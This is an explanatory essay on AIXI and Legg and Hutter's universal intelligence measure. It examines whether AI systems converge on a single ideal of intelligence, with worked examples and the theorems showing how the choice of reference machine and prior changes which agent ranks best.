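# AIXI and Whether AI Systems Converge on One Ideal of Intelligence

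## The claim that AI systems approach one ideal

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts in it to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No agent does better on average across all the tasks that a computer program can describe, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program could finish the calculations that define it, but some researchers think AI systems approach it as they improve. They place human intelligence well below AIXI and expect machines to surpass humans on the way there. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its fourteen authors, gives the fullest recent version of this view.

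The picture joins four assertions:

1. General intelligence has an ideal, an agent that is best at reaching goals across all sorts of tasks.
2. AI systems come closer to that ideal as they get better.
3. People are far below it.
4. Machines will therefore pass people and keep going.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Even if an ideal exists and people fall far below it, machines could stall near human level for lack of data or money. Machines could also surpass people at everything people care about without approaching any common ideal. Whether an ideal exists is largely a mathematical question, while the other claims depend on how real systems and real people perform.

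### Agents, environments and programs

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain the basic vocabulary with a gambling game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle a player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The player is the *agent*, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the *environment*. The guess is an action, the fallen coins are an observation, and the *reward* is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and the agent has to find that out by playing.

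Reward can stand for almost any goal, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter chose reward because a general test cannot assume that the agent understands instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

An environment is *computable* if some program can calculate its probabilities. The coin game is computable because a very short program can calculate that two heads come up a quarter of the time, even though no program can predict the next toss of a fair coin. Legg and Hutter defend the restriction to computable environments by arguing that no law of standard physics violates it.

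To compare programs by length, one has to fix the language they are written in. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that follows simple rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program that any other Turing machine can run. The theory uses one universal machine as its *reference machine*. An object's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on that machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most irregular strings of the same length have no description much shorter than themselves.

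The theory uses program length because observations alone never determine which explanation is right. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. People prefer the simpler rule, a habit known as Occam's razor. The theory formalizes this habit by halving the weight an explanation gets before any evidence comes in for every extra bit of program length. These starting weights form the *Solomonoff prior*.

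The agent then uses Bayesian updating to adjust the weights as evidence comes in. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the agent in the coin game considers only two explanations, fair coins and coins with heads on both sides. The program for the two-headed coins is three bits longer, so the agent starts with odds of eight to one for fair coins and should guess one head. The first toss shows two heads. Two-headed coins always land that way and fair coins do so a quarter of the time, so the odds for fair coins fall by a factor of four, to two to one. Fair coins are still more likely, but the agent now calculates that guessing two heads would win half the time and guessing one head a third of the time, so it should switch to guessing two.

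AIXI is the agent that does this with every computable environment at once and plans ahead over all the futures they allow. (The exact formula comes in the next section.)

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to build a measure of intelligence, which they define informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, an agent's *universal intelligence score* is its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with the weight halved for each extra bit of program length. The measure strongly favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation ranks above Deep Blue. They did not know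 where a person would rank. They thought people would do well in extremely simple environments, but wondered whether the overall human score might be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms.

### From Solomonoff to a measure of intelligence

AIXI's prior predates AIXI itself. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published a general theory of prediction that combines the predictions of all programs that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1965 to measure the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Gregory Chaitin arrived at related ideas in 1966. Hutter's survey *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents this body of work as the main basis of AIXI.

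Solomonoff's predictor cannot influence the data it receives. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the probabilities are known. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know the true probabilities, so Hutter used Solomonoff's mixture in their place. He called the result AIξ; the name AIXI came later. A second technical report, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), followed in December.

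The convergence claim relies on a ranking of intelligence that already appears in the April paper. Hutter describes intelligence there as a matter of degree, rising from crystals through viruses, bacteria, plants and apes to people, "possibly continued by AI systems or ET's". He argues that the best one can hope for is an ordering of systems by intelligence, and that *if* the ordering has a largest element, that element would be the most intelligent system possible. He allows for a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be compared. The 2007 score gave each agent a single number, which made every pair comparable.

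Hutter (2012) was more confident in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AIXI "could therefore be called the most intelligent agent" and that existing approaches to AI could be regarded as approximations of it. This view comes close to the convergence claim, though it is an interpretation of methods that other people developed for other reasons. Hutter also calls AIXI more a theory or definition than an algorithm. The universal intelligence measure is also hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, one can compute the score only in the limit of endless calculation.

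### What could converge, and what could be exceeded

"AI systems converge on AIXI" can mean at least two things, and people easily confuse both with a third.

*Convergence in score* means that successive systems get closer to AIXI's universal intelligence score. *Convergence in behaviour* means that they come to choose the actions AIXI would choose, including what they do about the reward signal. *Convergence with each other* means that different systems become more alike, whether or not they get closer to AIXI.

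A rising score does not determine how a system behaves. Genewein and colleagues note that two agents with similar scores short of the maximum may be good at very different things. Even near the maximum, behaviour can vary, because very complex environments carry so little weight that an agent could act as AIXI does in simple environments, act quite differently in very complex ones, and still score almost as high. Systems could also grow alike for reasons unrelated to any ideal, for instance because their makers train them on the same text. Convergence in behaviour matters most for safety, and some researchers expect it. The founders of AIXI Labs, a safety research group, believe that agents which keep learning and plan far ahead approach some version of AIXI, though they add that the claim needs more rigour.

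AIXI is ideal in the sense that no machine can surpass it on its own weighted average. This is true by definition, because AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. In a particular environment, though, other agents can easily do better. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because they take intelligence to mean doing what is likely to work given what one knows.

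The upper limit on intelligence is therefore a property of the measure, which depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing that machine changes the program lengths, and therefore the weights and possibly the ranking of agents. Legg and Hutter concede this. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, but they also say that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right one. The definition of the score sets no barrier at human level, so other agents can score higher than people.

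### The continuum in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues published their report in June 2026 and revised it in November. The report is mainly about what happens after AI reaches human level. It uses the universal intelligence score as a scale and places three points on it.

| Point on the continuum | Definition |
|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks |
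| ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Better than large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |
| Universal AI | AIXI, the end point, which more and more powerful ASIs can only approximate "from below" |

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. They specify 2010 because people with later technology could in principle build an ASI first and have it solve the problem. Programs that are superhuman in a single domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not count. AGI is a looser notion than it sounds, because current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to reach the median human level across the board will be superhuman at much of what it does.

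AIXI is a learning procedure, so its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training method. A trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system may well outperform AIXI on a given benchmark. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. Their reasons have little to do with AIXI. Digital systems can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, and copy themselves along with everything they have learned, and these advantages grow with computing power. AIXI adds a proof that there is room above human intelligence, up to a definite maximum, but the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to make progress toward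 that maximum. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below as they are given more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

The report gives a more direct argument for the claim that today's systems are approaching the ideal. Training a large model to predict internet text resembles universal compression under limited resources, since compression and prediction are two forms of the same ability. With planning added to the predictor, the design begins to resemble AIXI's. The report calls such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weak points of present models.

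Their other reservations are more fundamental. AIXI is incomputable, so it lies outside the class of environments it reasons about and cannot treat itself as part of the world. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. The choice of universal machine may matter in practice, although theorists often dismiss it because it changes program lengths by no more than a fixed amount. Progress may also be uneven, with systems far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Their final reservation is that the theory has not driven modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine.

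Average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one, and of the reservations, this bears most on the convergence claim. Genewein and colleagues answer that a narrower class of worlds would introduce strong assumptions, and they suggest training on as much data as possible from interesting sources. That may be good engineering, but it replaces the universal average with an average over whatever data people choose to collect. A system that does well on that data need not come close to AIXI's average performance over all computable worlds.

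### Objections

Some critics object to the single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that there are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighting them to get one number is arbitrary. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

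Others doubt that human success has much to do with generality of this kind. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong suggested that people would score very low on AIXI's scale. That would put them far from the ideal, but it also raises the question of why they have done so well with a low score. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether humans are general at all and want AI to specialise. Supporters of the claim can point out that aircraft surpassed birds, but aircraft did so only at particular jobs.

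A last objection, from a commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement, concerns training. The commenter grants that theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce such a series. The reason given is that developers use reward to shape the behaviour they want, while AIXI's goal is the reward itself.

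## How AIXI is defined and in what sense it is best

Several of these objections depend on exactly what AIXI is best at, which we can determine only from its definition. AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner that Hutter added. The theorems about the predictor are much stronger than those about the complete agent.

### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's predictor sees a string of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and estimates the probability that the next symbol is a 1. Its starting probabilities come from a thought experiment in which someone writes random programs for the reference machine by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chances. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

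```
ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))    over all programs p whose output begins with x
```

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum leaves out programs with superfluous bits at the end, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one. The "XI" in AIXI comes from the Greek letter ξ (xi).

The predictor calculates the probability that a 1 comes next by dividing the prior probability of "x followed by 1" by the prior probability of x. In effect, it discards every program whose output has disagreed with the data and takes a weighted average of the rest's predictions. Noise needs no special treatment because a fair coin corresponds to a large family of programs, one for each possible run of tosses. In the coin game, one toss of two coins cut the odds for fair coins by a factor of four because three quarters of the programs in that family predicted a different result.

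If a 1,000-bit program produces the string, this predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the string is. The program starts with weight 2^(−1000), and the data never rule it out. Each time the predictor favours the wrong symbol, programs with at least half of the remaining weight are eliminated. The total weight starts at one or less and cannot fall below 2^(−1000), so it can halve at most 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states that, in general, the number of errors is of the order of the string's complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related bound on confidence. The gap between certainty and the predictor's probability for the correct symbol, summed over all steps, is at most 0.69 times the complexity in bits.

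Most sources of data are partly random, and then even a perfect predictor makes mistakes. The right comparison is with a predictor that knows the true probabilities, which the theory calls μ. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first such result 14 years after his original theory. In the form Hutter uses for binary strings, it reads:

```
Σ  E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²]  ≤  ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + constant
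t
```

At step t, ξₜ is the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the next symbol being 0, and μₜ is the true probability. E is the average over all the strings the source might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the expected squared differences between ξₜ and μₜ add up to at most about 347, plus a constant, over an unlimited number of steps. Because this total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones.

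The theorem assumes that some program can compute the true probabilities and that the predictions do not influence what comes next. The symbols need not be independent, and the source may change over time as long as a program can describe the change. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so the predictor can still be wrong when a source switches to ones after printing a million zeros.

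Similar bounds hold when each prediction leads to a decision that can result in a loss. Suppose a source takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities still expects a million losses. Someone who relies on Solomonoff's predictor should expect at most about 54,000 more, or roughly 5%. Hutter (2007) concludes from results like these in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computation is ignored.

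### From predictions to actions

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its model of the world has to take actions as input. In AIXI, an environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and writes observations and rewards. Action, observation and reward together make up one cycle, and the agent lives for m cycles. In cycle k it chooses its action by this formula, which appears in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

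```
aₖ = arg max   Σ    …   max   Σ    (rₖ + … + rₘ)   Σ   2^(−ℓ(q))
         aₖ   oₖrₖ      aₘ   oₘrₘ                  q

where q runs over all programs with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ
```

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the cycle number. U is the reference machine, and ℓ(q) is again the length of program q in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum over q adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. Everything before cycle k has already happened, and AIXI learns from it because programs that don't reproduce it exactly contribute nothing to the sum. Everything from cycle k onwards is one possible future, and the bracket contains the total reward the agent would collect in it. Multiplying the bracket by the sum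 of weights scales that reward by how plausible the future is.

The remaining symbols describe the planning. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the action with the best average. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. The agent will have seen the result of cycle k before it chooses its action in cycle k+1, so a good plan can depend on that result. If every "max" stood to the left of every Σ, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions, whatever it learned along the way. With the order reversed, it could pick each action with knowledge of events that had not happened yet. Chess programs alternate in a similar way, but they assume that the opponent makes the most damaging reply, while AIXI averages over replies. The "arg max" means that the output is the best first action rather than the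 reward it leads to.

AIXI explores because useful information raises the rewards it can expect later, and its planning step counts those rewards like any others. The formula has no separate term for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, whereas an agent with a built-in bonus for novelty might keep exploring forever.

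The lifetime m has to come from outside the theory, and Hutter calls this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Making the lifetime infinite does not solve the problem. In his example, an agent earns nothing while it works, but n days of work entitle it to n² days of holiday. An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for 10 days and taking 100 off. An immortal agent can always get a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and never receives any reward.

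### A worked example

To illustrate the formula, suppose the agent acts for two cycles and there are only three possible environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The agent can choose action A, which gives a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in the other two, or action B, which gives a reward of 1 in environments 2 and 3 and 0 in environment 1.

The calculation starts with the last cycle. If the agent tried A first and earned 1, only environment 1 fits, so it should choose A again. If it earned 0, environments 2 and 3 remain, and it should switch to B. Similarly, if it tried B first, it should repeat B if it earned 1 and otherwise switch to A. Whichever action it tried first, the agent can then earn 1 in the second cycle in any of the three environments, so that cycle is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875.

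The scores for starting with A and starting with B differ only because of the first cycle. In that cycle, A earns 1 in environment 1, which has weight 0.5, while B earns 1 in environments 2 and 3, which have a combined weight of 0.375. Starting with A scores 1.375 in total and starting with B scores 1.25, so AIXI would start with A.

| Policy | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in environment 3 | Weighted score |
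|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with A, then adapt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.375 |
| Start with B, then adapt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |

An agent that always chooses B has the lowest score in the table, but in environment 2 it earns 2 while the overall winner earns 1. Similarly, AIXI has the best weighted average, but an agent with a poor average can still beat it in a particular environment. The ranking also depends on the weights. If environments 1 and 2 swapped weights, starting with B would win by 1.5 to 1.125. The weights depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change which agent ranks first.

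The winner never finds out whether it is in environment 2 or environment 3, and has no reason to, because the same action is rewarded in both. AIXI can act as well as possible without identifying which environment it is in.

### The score that AIXI maximises

Legg and Hutter turned this weighted average into their measure of intelligence:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)    over all environments μ in E
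```

Υ is the Greek capital upsilon, and π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action for every possible history. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. The score lies between 0 and 1.

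Because total reward is capped, the measure needs no discount rate or lifetime. Each environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much later rewards count. Without the cap, someone would have to decide this, and the decision can change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per cycle with one that averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it explores and then gets 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. With a fixed discount of 5% per cycle, for instance, planning more than about 20 cycles ahead would hardly matter.

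The weights depend on how complex each environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

To show that the score rises with ability, Legg and Hutter improve a simple agent step by step. In one test environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives 16 times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while an agent that looks two rewards ahead climbs. Changes like this, or a longer memory, raise the score in general. But Legg and Hutter also say that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish in theory which of two has the higher score. This is a problem for the claim that AI systems converge in score, since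 those systems are far more complex than the agents in these examples.

The proof that AIXI has the highest possible score is short. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that a policy's expected reward under a mixture of environments equals the weighted average of its rewards in each of them. An agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture therefore also maximises the weighted average. This requires only that the agent and the measure use the same weights and treat time in the same way. The proof works for any weights, so an agent with strange weights would also get the highest possible score on a measure that shared them.

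### How well AIXI does in a single environment

A maximal average would mean little if the agent did badly in most of the environments it might face. Two further results are relevant to this problem.

AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, but AIXI's is the highest possible. In the worked example, this test rules out always choosing B, because starting with B and then adapting does as well in environments 2 and 3 and better in environment 1. The test does not rule out this adaptive policy, even though it scores lower than the winner. Hutter treats Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent but does not present it as sufficient.

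The more informative result concerns learning. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per cycle approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. For some classes, no policy is self-optimising. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action sends the agent either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 1 does in the other. Any first action therefore sends the agent to hell in one of the two environments, before it can learn which one it is in.

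Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then so is the policy that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that class. A policy's shortfall is the reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the environment. The mixture policy's total shortfall, weighted across the class, is no larger than the self-optimising policy's, and its shortfall in any one environment is at most this total divided by that environment's weight. So if the self-optimising policy's shortfall per cycle shrinks to zero in every environment, the mixture policy's does too. The theorem covers several kinds of task in which an early mistake does no permanent damage: prediction, classification, repeated games, the choice between slot machines with unknown odds, and *ergodic* Markov decision processes. In an ergodic process, what happens next depends only on the current state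 and the agent's action, and the agent can always get back to any state.

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, summarises this result by saying that universal agents converge to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent could. But the theorem covers only an agent whose mixture is limited to environments from the favourable class, whereas AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including pairs like heaven and hell. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* more carefully attributes the property to a variant of AIXI.

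Convergence can also be extremely slow. Imagine a lock that opens for one combination of 20 bits. A predictor that guesses the bits one at a time, and sees the right answer after each guess, would make at most about 20 mistakes. An agent at the lock learns from each failure only that one combination is wrong, so it may need about a million attempts. Hutter uses a similar example to show that no bound based on complexity alone can guarantee fast success for an agent, although such bounds exist for predictors. He adds that this problem is not specific to AIXI, since every agent without inside knowledge faces it.

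AIXI can learn to predict well and still act suboptimally. Its predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but its predictions about actions it has stopped taking may stay wrong because it no longer sees their results. Hutter hoped that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes the failure to the choice of prior, since AIXI never comes to act optimally with a bad one, and notes that extra exploration can help. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter (2011) that no deterministic agent can meet a strong version of this standard of eventual optimality.

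### Specialists and trained models

In the worked example, the agent that always chooses B behaves like a specialist. It has the right answer for environments 2 and 3 built in, so it doesn't need the cycle that AIXI uses to find out which environment it is in. A chess program has the same kind of advantage because it comes with the rules of chess, while AIXI would have to work out from its observations and rewards that it was even playing a game.

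Hutter shows that if another policy beats AIXI in some environments, its gains there, multiplied by the weights of those environments, cannot exceed its weighted losses in the others. For example, always choosing B gains 1 in environment 2 and 1 in environment 3, a weighted total of 0.375, but loses 2 in environment 1, a weighted loss of 1.

A specialist can outdo AIXI at a complex task while doing only slightly worse at simpler ones. A loss of 1 in an environment with a 10-bit description allows a gain of about a million in one with a 30-bit description, if rewards there can be that large. Many of the tasks people care about, such as translating a contract or designing a drug, would need far longer descriptions than 30 bits, so the theorem hardly limits how far a specialist might outdo AIXI at one of them. A record on a narrow benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a system has moved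 closer to AIXI's score.

Differences in experience also make the comparison harder. A large language model has learned from much of the text on the internet, while AIXI in its first cycle has only its prior. *One Decade* describes a hypothetical robot controlled by AIXI, which without a teacher would at first simply run out of battery. Almost any trained system would beat AIXI at a practical task at that stage, but this wouldn't show which of the two learns better.

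The remedy is to place the model's training data in AIXI's history before the test begins. AIXI then drops every program that does not fit the data and has to learn only what the data leave open about the environment. In Hutter's example, if the agent's past observations happen to include the lock's combination, the million attempts shrink to a few. To compare AIXI instead with a model's training method, starting from nothing, Genewein and colleagues suggest scoring both on all the reward they collect while they learn.

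Trained models only approximate the ideal predictor, and an approximation that is close on average can still be much worse in particular environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose average loss over a whole sequence exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most a small number of bits, η. Averaged over environments with the usual weights, its additional squared error is at most proportional to η. In a single environment μ, however, the additional error can be as large as η · 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor, and it reaches that size for infinitely many environments. If η is 0.001 bits and K(μ) is 30 bits, η · 2^K(μ) is about a million.

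The construction starts with a good predictor and changes it only after one rare opening sequence, where it now guesses fifty-fifty for a very long time. This barely affects average performance because the opening hardly ever occurs, but in an environment that always starts with it, the predictor fails step after step. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models do well on benchmarks overall and poorly in rare situations. They also show that the damage stays limited if the test does not give any environment much more weight than the training did, and they take this as a reason to add training data for important but uncommon tasks. Their theorems cover only prediction, but they illustrate how a system could score very close to the ideal without behaving like it.

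### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

If AIXI has the highest possible score, then intelligence has a ceiling, at least on this measure. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) examines what that would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster without limit. At face value, he writes, a ceiling makes such an explosion impossible.

Hutter starts with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. Perfect play is easy to learn, and once a player has learned it, nobody can be more intelligent in that world, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. No realistic computer could carry out that search, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world may resemble chess in this respect, with AIXI's score as the limit.

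Part of the question is which scale to use. If perfect chess counts as 1, a program's intelligence I can rise steadily towards 1 without any dramatic change. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program goes from 10 at I = 0.9 to 1,000 at I = 0.999 and then towards infinity. Hutter considers the first scale more plausible because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

He also argues that a ceiling on the score might not limit an agent's power. Among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score could decide which one survives or gets to reshape the world. The score measures average reward over all computable environments, so it doesn't determine how much an agent can achieve in any one of them. The ceiling should therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about very capable machines.

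Hutter admits that people might already be near-optimal at achieving their goals, since behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given what someone was after. In that case, machines with similar senses would be somewhat more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so, and beyond that they could differ only in speed and available information. People could then record what fast machines did and follow it in slow motion. Hutter doubts this "but cannot rule it out". He is mainly extrapolating from the fact that dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good argument that the series should end with people. This makes room above human level plausible, but the mathematics of AIXI does not show how much there is.

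*Can Intelligence Explode?* also contains an early argument for convergence. Hutter imagines a virtual world in which artificial agents compete for a growing supply of computing power. He expects competition to favour intelligence until all the remaining agents aim to be AIXI and fall short only for lack of computing power. The weak step is from success in that world to success on average. Competition favours whatever works in the world where it takes place, so in environment 2 of the worked example, the agent that always chose B would have driven out the one with the highest score. Hutter himself observes that bacteria survive and reproduce very well without being very intelligent. His conclusion would require a world so varied and changeable that only general learners could keep up.

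## Theorems that limit the idea of a single best agent

### Changing the reference machine

AIXI has the highest weighted average, but the weights come from the reference machine. In the worked example, swapping the weights of environments 1 and 2 changed which agent ranked first.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that for any computable environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment almost entirely determines an agent's score. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore gets a weight of 1/2. The program for any other environment has to begin with a long row of zeros, followed by a program that would run it on an ordinary machine. If the row is ten zeros long, all the other environments together weigh less than a thousandth. An agent's score is then half its reward in the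 chosen environment, plus at most a thousandth. If that environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top.

Hibbard also describes an environment built to defeat AIXI. It contains a table of what AIXI might do in the first n cycles, and during those cycles it gives AIXI no reward and a rival agent full reward. If the measure uses a machine that gives this environment a high weight, the rival can outscore the original AIXI. An AIXI rebuilt for that machine would score highest again, but only because its weights would match those of the measure.

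It is hard to rule out contrived machines, such as one whose programming language encodes a game of chess in one bit. Legg and Hutter ask for a simple machine, but "simple" is hard to define without using another machine to measure it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how easily universal machines simulate one another and looked for a stable set of probabilities over them, but no such set exists. Requiring that two machines can run each other's programs with few extra bits limits how far they can differ, but someone still has to pick the first machine.

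Hibbard prefers to write the test environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This is sensible for a practical test, but the score would then measure competence in worlds like ours rather than a neutral average over all computable worlds. He also questions whether Occam's razor belongs in the measure. It gives an agent a reason to prefer short programs when looking for an explanation. In an intelligence test, however, the programs are the problems the agent has to solve, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. Their weight cannot keep rising with length, since infinitely many environments have to share a finite total.

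### Priors that mislead AIXI

The reference machine affects what AIXI does as well as how it scores. Leike and Hutter prove this with two priors that give every computable environment some weight, as the theory requires, but still make AIXI behave badly.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions. The reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as a code for scrambling the agent's actions. A 1 reverses the action in the corresponding cycle, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. All codes are equally likely, so the scrambled actions are uniformly random whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI has no reason to prefer one action over another. They call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and because a longer lifetime would break the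 construction.

The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling. Take any policy that a program can carry out, such as pressing the same button forever. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows this policy. Once the agent deviates, ν gives it zero reward forever. The new prior combines the two:

```
ξ′ = ½ · ν  +  (ε/2) · ξ
```

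Here ε is a small number, and the weights need not add up to one. If ε is 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight. The agent therefore assigns about 99% probability to never getting any reward again if it deviates from the policy. Even if it got the maximum reward in the remaining 1% of cases, its expected reward would be below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so.

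Experience does not help the agent reject ν, because ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys. This holds even if the agent sees others break the rule unharmed. The agent could refute ν only by disobeying, which looks too dangerous to try. In a prediction task, for instance, AIXI might follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that considered only the next reward would avoid this problem because it would ignore later punishment.

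Computable relatives of AIXI can have bad priors too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

These constructions show that an agent's universal intelligence score depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when measured on the original machine. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

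Pareto optimality does not single out a best agent either, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. It ruled out always choosing B in the worked example, but that example had only three environments. Suppose a policy P is not Pareto optimal because a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever if it does not. This environment is computable, since its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. P does better than the rival there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for every P.

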